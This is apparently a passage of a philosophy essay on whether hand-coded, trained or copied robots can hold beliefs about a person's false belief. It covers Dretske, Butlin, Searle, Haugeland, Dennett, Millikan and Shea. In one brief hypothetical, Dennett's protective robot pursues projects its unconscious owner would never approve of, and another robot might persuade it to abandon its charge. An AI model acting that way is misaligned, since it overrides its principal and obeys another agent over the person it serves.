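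Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that rule-based systems have only dispositions like fragility, while systems that learn from reward can have abilities. A vase is fragile without doing anything to become so, but people have to practise to be able to play chess. They admit that an ability could in principle come from neural tinkering or programming instead. But they think it is misleading to dwell on this, because living creatures also need practice to keep their abilities. A trained dog will lose the ability to sit on command if it goes long enough without being told to. That is a good reason to think that learning is central to what dogs can do, but it doesn't help to distinguish the trained robot from the hand-coded one, because neither frozen weights nor written rules deteriorate without practice.

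### Does learning let content explain behaviour?

Dretske required learning because he thought it gave content a role in explaining behaviour. Ludwig argues that it doesn't. On Dretske's theory, R represents red pellets only once it has the function of indicating them, and it acquires that function when the bird learns to peck because of what R indicates. By the time R has its content, it is already causing the bird to peck, so the content comes too late to explain how the connection between R and pecking formed. That connection formed because R correlated with red pellets before it represented anything.

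Ludwig considers the reply that content is still relevant because it points to the earlier correlation, which was the actual cause. He asks why, in that case, we don't just mention the correlation. The reply also weakens the case for requiring learning. If content only has to point to a past correlation that explains the connection, then the content of an instinctive state could point to correlations in the lives of the animal's ancestors, and Dennett's objection applies again.

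Ludwig also objects that people can act on one belief in countless ways. Someone who believes that you have insulted him might insult you back, hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If the belief gets its content from being recruited to cause one kind of movement, that content won't explain any of the others. For example, the robot's training linked some internal state to the answer "basket". If the robot later used the same state to warn Sally or to play a trick on her, the state's content would not explain this on Dretske's account, because the robot never learned to do those things.

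Dretske could say that learning recruits a state to play a general role in combination with other states, rather than to cause a single movement. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, since a reward strengthens whatever preceded it, regardless of what the state is about. His doubt may be too strong for neural networks, which can learn to use one internal pattern in many tasks. But a theory that relied on this would need much more detail than the example of the bird provides.

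A third objection appeals to intuition. When we ask why someone opened a window, we don't seem to be asking about her distant past. Ludwig says that even if we became convinced she had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain her action by saying she wanted fresh air.

### Does the hand-coded robot learn after all?

The hand-coded robot uses what Sally sees to update its record of where she thinks the marble is. This is learning in an everyday sense, but not the kind Dretske requires. The bird had to learn to peck when it is in R, but it doesn't have to learn anything new each time it sees a pellet, because perception puts it into R straight away. Engineers wrote the corresponding step for the robot, from Sally's record to the spoken answer, so forming and revising particular records doesn't meet the second condition.

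One could respond by rejecting the learning condition. If someone asks why the robot said "box" yesterday and "basket" today, the natural explanation is that it had recorded different things about what Sally saw. We can also use this explanation to work out what the robot would say if she had seen the marble go into a drawer instead. Dretske would reply that we still haven't explained why the record controls the answer at all, and that to explain this we have to look at what the engineers did. That's true, but it doesn't make the first explanation a bad one.

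The engineers could also narrow the gap by adding a rule that compares the robot's predictions with where people actually look, and disconnects the records from the answers if the predictions keep failing. If the connection were still there after a month among people, that would be partly because the records had been right. The robot would have kept an old response because of its own experience, though it wouldn't have acquired a new one.

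*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a direct reply to Dretske, distinguishes between a system acquiring a representational state and a state it already has becoming representational. A central bank can print a note weeks before issuing it, and the note later becomes money without any change to the paper. The reply suggests that engineers could likewise load a machine in advance with states "destined" to acquire particular representational properties. This would keep Dretske's general approach while allowing a "tempered version of the classical dream in AI". If this is right, a hand-coded robot might need only a little experience of the right kind for its states to become representational.

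### Butlin on what kind of learning counts

Butlin makes the opposite objection, that the theory counts too many things as agents. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Engineers trained it to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to each category, and an algorithm compared the result with the correct label and adjusted the weights slightly. After many images, some pattern of activity in the network might correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda". Training kept the weights that produce this answer because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, and Dretske would have to call it an agent.

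Butlin finds this implausible because AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, and a heart isn't an agent. He attributes this lack of a goal to AlexNet's training, which was supervised. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the system's output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a numerical reward, and the system's outputs help determine the situation it faces next. To do well, it may have to choose an output that earns nothing now but makes reward possible later.

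A network known as DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score, worked this way. DQN used a method that estimates the total future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every action, the algorithm adjusts its estimate in the direction of the "temporal difference error":

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the situation it has now reached, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less.

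Suppose a robot faces a cupboard with a marble inside. It can press a button, which earns 3 points and ends the round. Or it can open the cupboard, which earns nothing, and then take the marble, which earns 10 points and ends the round. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot moves each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the cupboard, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. When it takes the marble, the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for taking the marble rises to 5. When it opens the cupboard in the second round, the estimate for the next step is 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for opening rises to 2.25.

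| Rounds in which the robot has opened the cupboard | Estimate for opening it | Estimate for taking the marble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

After three rounds, the estimate for opening the cupboard is higher than 3 points, the most the button can earn. The robot now prefers to open the cupboard, even though doing so has never earned a point by itself. Its training has made it do one thing for the sake of another, which AlexNet's training could not do.

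Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs contribute to later reward. An agent remains one if engineers freeze its weights after training, because its outputs still result from that process. But if engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first, the second would not be an agent. If it opened a cupboard, it would do so because that was the correct answer in its training data. Butlin also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word, because their predictions during training don't affect what they read next. He notes that developers had already trained some language models, including InstructGPT, further with reinforcement learning.

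The hardest case for Butlin is a planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions using a model of the environment that its programmer supplied. It may open the cupboard because it has calculated that this is the way to the marble. Butlin denies that the planner is an agent, since it hasn't learned anything, but he accepts that a system is an agent if it makes the same kind of calculation with a model built from its own experience. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) even argues that such learners may reasonably be said to act for reasons. It is hard to believe that the planner has no reason to open the cupboard just because someone else supplied its model. Butlin objects to theories based only on the reasoning behind an output, because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning when choosing an output, so it would be hard to distinguish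 them on such theories. This shows that a history of learning can make a difference when a system does little reasoning, but not that a system that does reason needs such a history too.

Butlin is writing about agency, so someone could accept his verdict on AlexNet without denying that the network represents pandas. He agrees that supervised learning gives functions to parts of a network. On theories that derive content from function, AlexNet's "panda" pattern could be true or false of a picture even if the network never acts. Whether such a state counts as a belief depends on how closely belief is tied to action, and Dretske tied them very closely.

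### Chicks that chase their food

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson also made sensitivity to the effects of action a condition for saying that an animal does something because it wants an outcome and believes the action will produce it. For belief, the behaviour must depend on the animal's experience of the connection between action and outcome, so the animal should stop the action if it no longer produces the outcome. For desire, the behaviour should change when the outcome loses its value for the animal.

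Heyes and Dickinson discussed an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, who gave chicks a bowl of food that moved away twice as fast as a chick ran towards it, and came closer if the chick ran away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They took this as evidence that a chick's approach to food is not caused by a belief that approaching it will get the chick fed.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff disputed this interpretation in *Cognitive Ethology and the Intentionality of Animal Behaviour* (1995), and argued that researchers should also study behaviour in the conditions in which it evolved. Outside Hershberger's runway, food doesn't move away from a chick that runs towards it. A chick might believe that running towards food is the way to get it, and believe this too firmly for a few sessions in the runway to change its mind. Similarly, a man who is sure he left his keys in the house may search it for days,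 and we wouldn't conclude that he has no belief about where they are.

The test concerns an animal's beliefs about what its own actions will achieve, so it doesn't apply directly to beliefs about Sally. But engineers could run a similar test on the robots by hiring people who always look for things somewhere other than where they left them. The hand-coded robot would keep predicting that these people will look where they left things, and so would the trained robot if its weights were frozen. On this test, past training doesn't help a robot that can no longer learn, whereas for Dretske and Butlin the past training is what counts.

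### The hand-coded robot and the trained robot

On Dretske's theory, the hand-coded robot has no beliefs about Sally. Its record for her correlates with what she has seen, but the robot never learned to base its answers on that record. The trained robot probably does have beliefs. It was corrected on thousands of scenes, so something in its network presumably correlates with where an absent person last saw an object, and training kept the weights that connect this to its answers because of that correlation.

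Suppose training produced exactly the arrangement that the engineers wrote by hand, with a separate record for each person and the same rule for updating it. The two robots would then work and behave in the same way, but Dretske would still say that only the trained one has beliefs. Anyone who accepts this must think that a difference in the past is enough by itself to determine which robot has beliefs. Ludwig's argument about the order of events is most damaging here, because it removes the advantage that the past was supposed to give the trained robot.

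By Butlin's standard, the trained robot isn't an agent either. Engineers corrected it by giving it the right answer for each scene, and its answers never affected what Sally did next, so it is in the same position as AlexNet. The engineers could change this by putting the robot in the room with Sally and rewarding it whenever she gets her marble back. It might then learn to point to the box before she reaches for the basket, because pointing leads to the reward.

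Even if the trained robot does have a belief, it may not be a belief about what Sally *thinks*. In its training scenes, a person always thought an object was where she had last seen it, and looked for it there. An internal state that tracked only what she had seen would have led to the same corrections as one that tracked what she believed. Dretske's conditions explain how learning could give the state some content, but in scenes like these they don't determine whether that content concerns what she saw or what she believed.

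## Is the meaning of a machine's states borrowed from its makers?

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, use the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" to explain why many philosophers think that words and pictures are about things only in a borrowed way. The printed marks are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. If English speakers had given the name "Elba" to a different island, the same marks would have meant something different. A historian's belief that Napoleon was exiled to Elba seems different, because nobody has to interpret it for it to be about Napoleon. On this view, the belief has original intentionality and the sentence has only derived intentionality.

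The meaning of a machine's states seems to be borrowed, like the meaning of a sentence. Dennett and Haugeland imagine putting an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. The system is still a reference book, even if a naive user might think there was somebody at the other end. A chess computer is a little more independent, since some of its states represent the position on the board and it has the goal of winning, but it still seems to be our toy. Dennett and Haugeland say this line of thought has persuaded many people that no artefact could have original intentionality, though they add that "it is not really an argument".

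The hand-coded robot keeps a record labelled "Sally". The label is like the ink marks, because the engineers chose it and know whom it stands for. They could rename the record "X17" and the robot would work exactly as before. The important question is whether the record, under any label, is about Sally even if nobody reads it that way.

"Derived" can also mean two things, which the philosopher Steven Horst treats separately in *Symbols, Computation* (2012). Someone else's thoughts may have caused a state's meaning, or the meaning may consist in someone else's interpreting the state. A pupil's belief about Napoleon derives from her teacher's in the causal sense, but it is her belief, and she will keep it after the teacher has forgotten it. The ink marks depend on people more deeply, because their meaning consists in people's interpreting them. The robot's makers obviously caused its states,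 so the objection is only interesting if the meaning of those states depends on interpretation as the ink marks' meaning does.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that the meaning of a machine's states is borrowed from its makers. Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

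Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second pile, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. Then they pass in a third pile, with more rules about which symbols to hand back. Unknown to Searle, these people call the piles "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call what he hands back "answers". After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand a word of the story and can't tell that it's about a restaurant.

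Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. He argues that if he doesn't come to understand Chinese by following it, neither does the computer. A program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, but these rules don't give the symbols semantics, or meaning. He concludes that the intentionality computers seem to have really belongs to the people who write the programs and use the results.

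Many people reply that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and the piles of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. John Haugeland, who introduced the distinction between original and derivative intentionality, discussed this answer in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). He agreed that the man wouldn't understand but called this "quite beside the point", because nobody had ever suggested that the processor would.

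If a second system were running in Searle's head, it might understand things that Searle doesn't, so his own failure to understand doesn't prove that nothing in his head does. But Searle is right that this only leaves the possibility open. The main reason to believe in the second system is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

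### Putting the program in a robot

The man in the Chinese room has no contact with hamburgers, and one might think this is why he doesn't understand the symbols for them. The "robot reply" therefore imagines that the computer controls a robot that sees through a camera, walks about and hammers nails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which a symbol stands for something because of how the two are causally connected.

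Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only "as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

Suppose Searle does the hand-coded robot's work. When Sally puts the marble in the basket, the camera sends him a squiggle, and following the rules, he copies it into the third column of a ledger. Anne moves the marble while Sally is out, and he changes the first column but not the third. When the question about Sally's belief arrives, he copies out the squiggle from the third column, and a loudspeaker says "basket". He has never heard of Sally, but that squiggle is in the third column because of what she saw, and a different one would be there if she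 had put the marble in the box. This is true whether or not Searle knows it or anyone interprets the ledger.

A causal theorist will say that this connection is what gives the entry its content, and that Searle's ignorance is no more relevant than the ignorance of a single nerve cell. Searle denies that the connection is enough, but the thought experiment only tells us what the man understands, so it doesn't give us much reason to agree. He also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply has already conceded that thinking isn't *just* a matter of manipulating symbols. That's correct, and it defeats strong AI as he defined it. It doesn't follow that a robot can't have beliefs, since it might have them because of its program together with its connections to the world. (Dretske accepted Searle's point about the room, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi explains, and thought learning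 could supply what was missing.)

### Would it help if the program had learned?

Searle's examples in 1980 were programs that people had written, but he says that a system could give a native speaker's answers without understanding Chinese "regardless of how it was programmed". He also considers a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man running this simulation by opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

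The same goes for a trained neural network. Its weights are numbers, and with enough time and paper, the man could work through the whole network by following instructions such as "multiply the last result by 0.8, subtract 1.1, and pass on whatever is left if it is above zero". Having him train the network wouldn't help either, because training also follows rules. He would compare each output with the correct one and change some of the weights slightly, and he could repeat this until the answers were excellent without ever learning who Sally was.

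If Searle's argument is sound, it applies to the trained robot as much as to the hand-coded one. If it fails because a camera can connect symbols to the world, it also fails for the hand-coded robot, which has a camera too. Someone who thinks that learning makes the difference needs a separate argument.

Searle says that an artefact could think. He argues that if people built a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, it would think, because duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. He allows that other materials might work too, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. In his view, a machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's, and running a program doesn't supply them, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

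Searle doesn't say what these powers are, beyond their ability to produce intentionality, so we can't check whether a robot's circuits have them. His comparison also assumes that belief, like rain, isn't real when simulated, but some things are. If a computer simulates a clerk adding up a bill, the total is a real total that the customer can pay.

### Haugeland on having something at stake

Haugeland thought that machines lacked something else, a concern for whether they are right. He told Pagondiotis that a state can be about a thing only if it is possible to be wrong about that thing, in a way that depends on the thing itself. He gave the example of science, where a theory is compatible with only some of the results that an experiment could conceivably produce, so scientists always run the risk that their observations will contradict it. A person who didn't "give a damn" whether theory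 and observation agreed couldn't be a scientist.

Haugeland called this ordinary responsibility, and thought there was also a deeper kind. When years of effort fail to remove a conflict, a responsible scientist has to consider giving up the whole theory. He was "quite confident" that computers can't take responsibility, because a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority.

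Suppose the hand-coded robot predicts that Sally will look in the basket, but she walks straight to the box. A person who had made that prediction would be surprised and might wonder whether Sally had peeked. The robot waits for the next question. The trained robot changed whenever its answers were wrong during training, but an algorithm made those changes. The robot wasn't trying to be right, so its history of learning isn't enough to meet Haugeland's standard.

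*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends this standard and applies it to large language models. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, the article argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. It criticises "additive" theories of understanding and contrasts them with "transformative" ones. Roughly, on an additive theory, engineers could build a system that understands language without caring about anything, and could add caring later if they wanted. On a transformative theory, a creature that cares about things has a different kind of grasp of language from the start, so engineers could not build that grasp first and then add the caring.

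That may be too much to require for a belief about a marble, whether or not it is right about understanding at its fullest. A four-year-old who passes the Sally–Anne task has never had to consider abandoning a whole way of seeing the world. Haugeland himself described this deeper responsibility as a condition of the kind of original intentionality distinctive of humanity, and he required it only "at least sometimes and in some people". A robot that lacks it might still have the kind of beliefs that a dog or a small child has.

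The point about refusing is also less secure than it looks. Engineers could build a robot that drops a rule when its predictions keep failing. Haugeland would say that the robot was only obeying a higher rule about when to drop the lower one. He calls the suggestion that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is doing the same "absurd, and even vile". Many people will share his reaction, but he gives little argument for it in the interview.

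### Dennett's protective robot

In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett suggested that people are survival machines for their genes, and that the meaning of their thoughts is therefore as derived as the meaning of a robot's states. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers simply dismissed this suggestion.

The argument starts with an American drinks machine, which also appears in Dennett and Haugeland's article. The machine goes into a state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. It sometimes goes into Q when a customer inserts a worthless metal disc, and we call this a mistake because the owners want quarters. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its owners now want quarter-balboas,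 so going into Q for an American quarter is now a mistake. The meaning of Q has changed only because the owners' purposes have changed.

Most philosophers would happily say this about a drinks machine. Dennett's next example is much more sophisticated.

1. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to do it is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you, so you build a robot that carries the capsule, finds energy and keeps out of danger.
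2. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers' robots will be competing for the same supplies, and yours needs to work out when to cooperate with them. It may begin projects that last a century and that you would never have approved. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you.
3. According to those who think artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot never really plans or decides anything. Its states have meaning only because you built it to serve your purposes.
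4. But natural selection produced human bodies in a similar way. They are, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, "survival machines" for genes. People have projects of their own, some of which do their genes no good at all, but people exist only because bodies like theirs preserved those genes.
5. So if the robot's meanings are merely derived because it began as a survival machine for something else, ours are merely derived too.

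Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived too. He thinks it is real but comes from natural selection, which favours some designs over others for good reasons without representing those reasons. A shopping list in the head, he says, has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. If he is right, derived intentionality can be genuine, and the robot's plans could be as real as ours. A robot guessing whether a rival knew about a hidden fuel supply could really have a belief about what the rival knew.

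Dennett also accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about what a state means. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the signal from its eye means "fly", it is false, but if it means "small dark moving thing", it is true. We can ask what the signal is for, but when the reasons it evolved support more than one answer, Dennett thinks there is nothing further to find out.

### What a defender of original intentionality can answer

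The obvious reply to Dennett is that genes have no meaning to give. Ink marks get their meaning from speakers who already mean something by them, and the sleeper really does want to wake up in 2401, but genes don't want anything. Evolution explains how we came to have brains that can think about things, but our thoughts can't get their meaning from it. Dennett acknowledges this difference between his story and Dawkins's, and answers that the chain of derivation has to end somewhere. He thinks it is fitting that it ends in a process that represents nothing.

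I think many philosophers would agree that this reply works only if "derived" means "dependent on someone's interpretation", not just "caused by something earlier". On that reading, the sleeper's robot looks much more like us. In the year 2200, its owner is unconscious and nobody else is examining its circuits, yet its record of where a rival has gone still determines which way it turns. The sleeper caused it to have such records, much as a teacher causes a pupil to have beliefs, but isn't awake to interpret them. A defender of the reply who wants to exclude the robot has to say what it lacks besides a natural origin.

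Searle can accept everything Dennett says about genes, because his own argument never relied on origins. He can still maintain that evolution gave us brains with the right causal powers, while the sleeper gave the robot only a program. Dennett's parallel is effective against the argument that the robot's states can't have meaning of their own because somebody made it for a purpose, but not against an argument about how the robot works on the inside.

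### Does it take a mind to know one?

A robot might have beliefs about marbles without having any beliefs about beliefs. To form those, it may need wants and worries of its own, or it may just need information about other people's, depending on how mindreading works.

The theory account holds that people understand others by applying a body of information about minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cognitive scientists usually mean a tacit theory, which guides people's judgements even though they can't state it. The philosopher David Lewis thought the information was already implicit in platitudes about how mental states relate to what people perceive and do. For example, people usually believe what they see, and they look for a thing where they think it is. A robot would need to store such information and apply it to what it observes. It would have to represent Sally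 as wanting her marble, but it wouldn't have to want a marble itself. The hand-coded robot already contains one such platitude, and engineers could add many more.

Simulation theorists think people use their own minds as models. On the moderate version, a man predicting what Sally will do pretends that he put a marble in the basket and went out. He notices that he would look in the basket, and projects this onto Sally. A robot that worked this way would need beliefs and decisions of its own, and the ability to run the same machinery on pretend inputs without acting on the result. The hand-coded robot never looks for anything, so it has no such machinery to run. But engineers could give it a program for fetching marbles, then feed that program Sally's record in place of the robot's own. The robot would then predict where Sally will look by working out where it would look in her position.

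Moderate simulation also requires the robot to attribute states to itself before it projects them, and experiments on language models can examine whether self-ascription and mindreading can occur separately. In the radical version, the simulator imagines being Sally without using any concept of belief, even about itself. Such a robot might predict people extremely well, but it is hard to see how it could attribute a false belief to Sally without any way to represent her as believing something. In either version, if the robot's own fetching program only works *as if* it had beliefs, running the program on Sally's behalf won't make those beliefs real.

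Simulation is most plausible for understanding people's feelings about themselves. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of notes on Haugeland, retells a folk tale in which Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out. His hook catches on a rock, and when he pulls it free, he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. A robot with a good theory could work out that Khoja falsely believes he has rescued the moon, but a theory may not be enough to understand his pride. Haugeland held that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense of an experience making that self larger or smaller. He predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared this "ego involvement".

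*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) argues that Haugeland hadn't shown that a system must simulate ego involvement to understand it, and that even if it must, it could do so without having any ego involvement itself. Similarly, a doctor who has never been depressed can learn what depressed patients tend to believe and how they are likely to behave, and an actor can work out what a humiliated man would do next without feeling humiliated. Their understanding may be thinner than that of someone who has been through the experience, but they do attribute mental states, often correctly.

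### Does content require consciousness?

One might still think that nothing is really about anything unless a conscious mind means it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* observes that people who dismiss a computer's apparent intelligence because it has no feelings seem to assume this. Others think that cognition is possible without felt experience, and the encyclopedia suggests that orthodox Christians may think of God and the angels this way.

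Probably the best argument for the requirement is that experience seems to make our thoughts definite. Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly like someone calculating quus. The trained robot's record raises the same problem, because neither its behaviour nor its training settles whether the record is about what Sally saw or what she thinks. But a person who is adding seems to know, immediately and from the inside, that she means plus. If her meaning is definite but causes and behaviour don't settle it, something else must, and conscious experience is the natural candidate. A robot without experience would have only states that we could interpret in different ways.

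Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can reply that experience doesn't settle it either. Even if she had a particular feeling whenever she thought "plus", she couldn't tell from it whether 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5, a point Kripke also makes. What seems to matter is how she would go on, including which answers she would give, which she would correct and why, which is a matter of functional role. A robot has dispositions of this kind too. If someone tells Sally by phone that the marble is now in the box, a robot that tracks only what she has seen will still answer "basket", while one that tracks what she thinks will change its answer.

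A defender of consciousness can say that dispositions are finite and some deviant interpretation will always fit them all. Functionalists can accept, with Dennett, that a little indeterminacy remains in people as well as robots, however definite our thoughts feel.

Functionalists can also point to beliefs that nobody is experiencing. A woman who is asleep still believes that her key is in her coat pocket. Searle later argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only because it could become conscious, and she could bring this belief to mind if someone woke her. But she may also get up in the morning thinking about something else, put on the coat and reach into the pocket at the front door. The belief then guides her hand without her experiencing it, and functionalists say a robot's states could guide its actions in the same way.

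## If a learned state is copied, does the copy have it too?

A robot loaded with weights copied from another robot never learned anything itself, but those weights are a product of learning. Dretske required the system itself to have learned, which seems to rule the copy out. Butlin writes that his claims about artificial agents concern particular implementations of an algorithm, so he couldn't count a copy as an agent merely because it runs the same network as the original.

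But denying that a copy has beliefs has odd results. Engineers often train a network on a large bank of processors and then copy the finished weights into the machines that will use them. If the "trained" robot was made this way, it too contains a copy and so would have no beliefs. Moving a robot's weights to a new memory chip would also destroy its beliefs, even though the weights stayed the same. Dretske could reply that the network did the learning and survives the move. But if the old chip keeps working in another robot, both robots contain the network, and it's hard to see why only one should have beliefs.

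### What a state is for

Function-based theories of content offer a solution, because what explains a state's existence may lie outside the individual's own past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Proponents generally take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some other natural process of selection, favoured it for. For instance, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore its function, and a heart that thumps without pumping is defective.

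Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed two of the best-known theories of this kind. For Millikan, the content of a representation is what had to be true in the past for the mechanism that uses it to do its job. When a signal from the eye made an ancestral frog's tongue shoot out, the frog got fed only if there was food in front of it, so on Millikan's account the signal means that there is food there. For Papineau, the function of a belief is to help satisfy desires, and its content is the condition under which the actions it prompts would satisfy them. Sally wants her marble, and her belief sends her to the basket. Going there would get her the marble only if it were in the basket, so she believes that it is in the basket, even though Anne has moved it.

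### Why copying passes on functions

A baby's lungs have the function of breathing before she takes her first breath, because her ancestors' lungs did this work and the genes that build lungs passed from parent to child. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan gives a general account of such copying. Roughly, one thing is a reproduction of another if it resembles the original in some respect and would have differed in a corresponding way had the original been different. A reproduction has a function if it exists partly because earlier members of its family had a certain effect.

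The copied robot's weights fit this account well, because each one matches the original's and would have been different if the original's had been. The technician copied this network, rather than a less accurate earlier version, because it gave the right answers. So the copy has an internal state that tracks what Sally saw partly because a similar state did so in the trained robot. On Millikan's theory, the copy inherits the state's function, and if function fixes content, it inherits the content too. If the file was corrupted during copying and the copy answers "box", Millikan can say that the copy is malfunctioning, because its state still has the function of tracking what Sally saw.

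The technician might also copy the trained robot's memory, including yesterday's entry "Sally: marble in basket". The new robot would then have a record about a woman it had never seen. On a function-based theory, the entry can still be about Sally, because it depends on what she did, through the other robot's camera. But it can't be a memory of seeing her. It is more like what someone knows about a stranger from a friend's letter.

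### Shea's sources of function

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a longer list of what can determine a function. He begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly, reaching them from different starting points and despite obstacles. For what he calls a stabilized function, the system must also have produced the outcome in the past with one of the effects he lists.

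1. Producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it. Shea words this to cover cultural transmission as well as natural selection.
2. Producing the outcome contributed, through learning from feedback, to the system's disposition to produce it. For example, a child learns to clap because clapping makes her parent smile.
3. The system is an organism, and producing the outcome contributed directly to its persistence.

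These sources can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres gains a new function from learning, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or offspring.

Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of functions. If an engineer built a robot to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, blowing itself up would be its function, even though no feedback could have stabilized that behavior. But Shea sets design aside when explaining where underived content comes from because, like Dretske, he won't use anyone else's mental states to explain it. So on his account the hand-coded robot has a real function, predicting where people will look, but design alone gives its records only derived content.

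It's less clear where the copied robot belongs, because Shea's learning condition concerns the system's own disposition and the copy did no learning. The evolutionary condition might suit it better, since engineers who copy the networks that predict people well and delete the rest are running something like a selection process. Breeders chose which collies to mate because they wanted dogs that could herd, yet few people would say that a collie's perception of a sheep has only derived content. So the fact that engineers also choose according to what they want may not reduce this process to design. If that comparison holds, it also strengthens the case that a hand-written program that has outlasted its rivals through many versions has more than derived content.

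Shea's theory covers only what he calls subpersonal representations, such as those that guide a hand to a grape, not beliefs or desires. It could show that a robot's record is about what Sally saw without showing that the robot believes anything.

### Swampman

The scrapyard robot resembles Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson said that the replica couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean what he meant by "house", because it hadn't learned the word in a context that would give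 it that meaning. He didn't see how it could have any thoughts at all.

Davidson based his conclusion on how people learn words, but function-based theories lead to the same one. If content requires function and function requires a history, then Swampman, who is a few seconds old, has no beliefs, and neither does the scrapyard robot.

Many philosophers find this absurd and conclude that the theories are false. When a car comes towards Swampman, he jumps out of the way, and if asked why, he says he saw it coming. His brain does everything that Davidson's did. If someone replaced the trained robot with the scrapyard one overnight, Sally would get exactly the same help in the morning. It seems strange that only one of them would represent what she thinks.

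Millikan accepts the verdict because she holds that biological and psychological kinds are historical. Swampman therefore isn't a member of ours, and what we know about people applies to him only by luck. Papineau argues that his theory is a claim about what beliefs turn out to be, as chemists found that water is H₂O, and not an analysis of the everyday concept of belief. On his view, imagining Swampman no more refutes the theory than imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water refutes the chemists.

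Papineau's reply is good, but it makes the theory depend more on how it handles real cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory based on evolutionary history alone would struggle with language models, which did not evolve. Copied networks and networks that engineers have edited by hand are also real cases. All of these have histories, though unusual ones, so a function-based theory that allows for learning and copying can at least be applied to them.

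Shea makes the verdict easier to accept by arguing that a system like Swampman would lack content only briefly. He imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a device that always moves to a certain point on the bench. A random event then makes it move to a different point. We could call this a failure to reach the first point or a success in reaching the second, and nothing about the device favours either description. But if the device has already recharged from a power source at the first point, its visits there help to explain why it is still running, so going elsewhere is now a failure.

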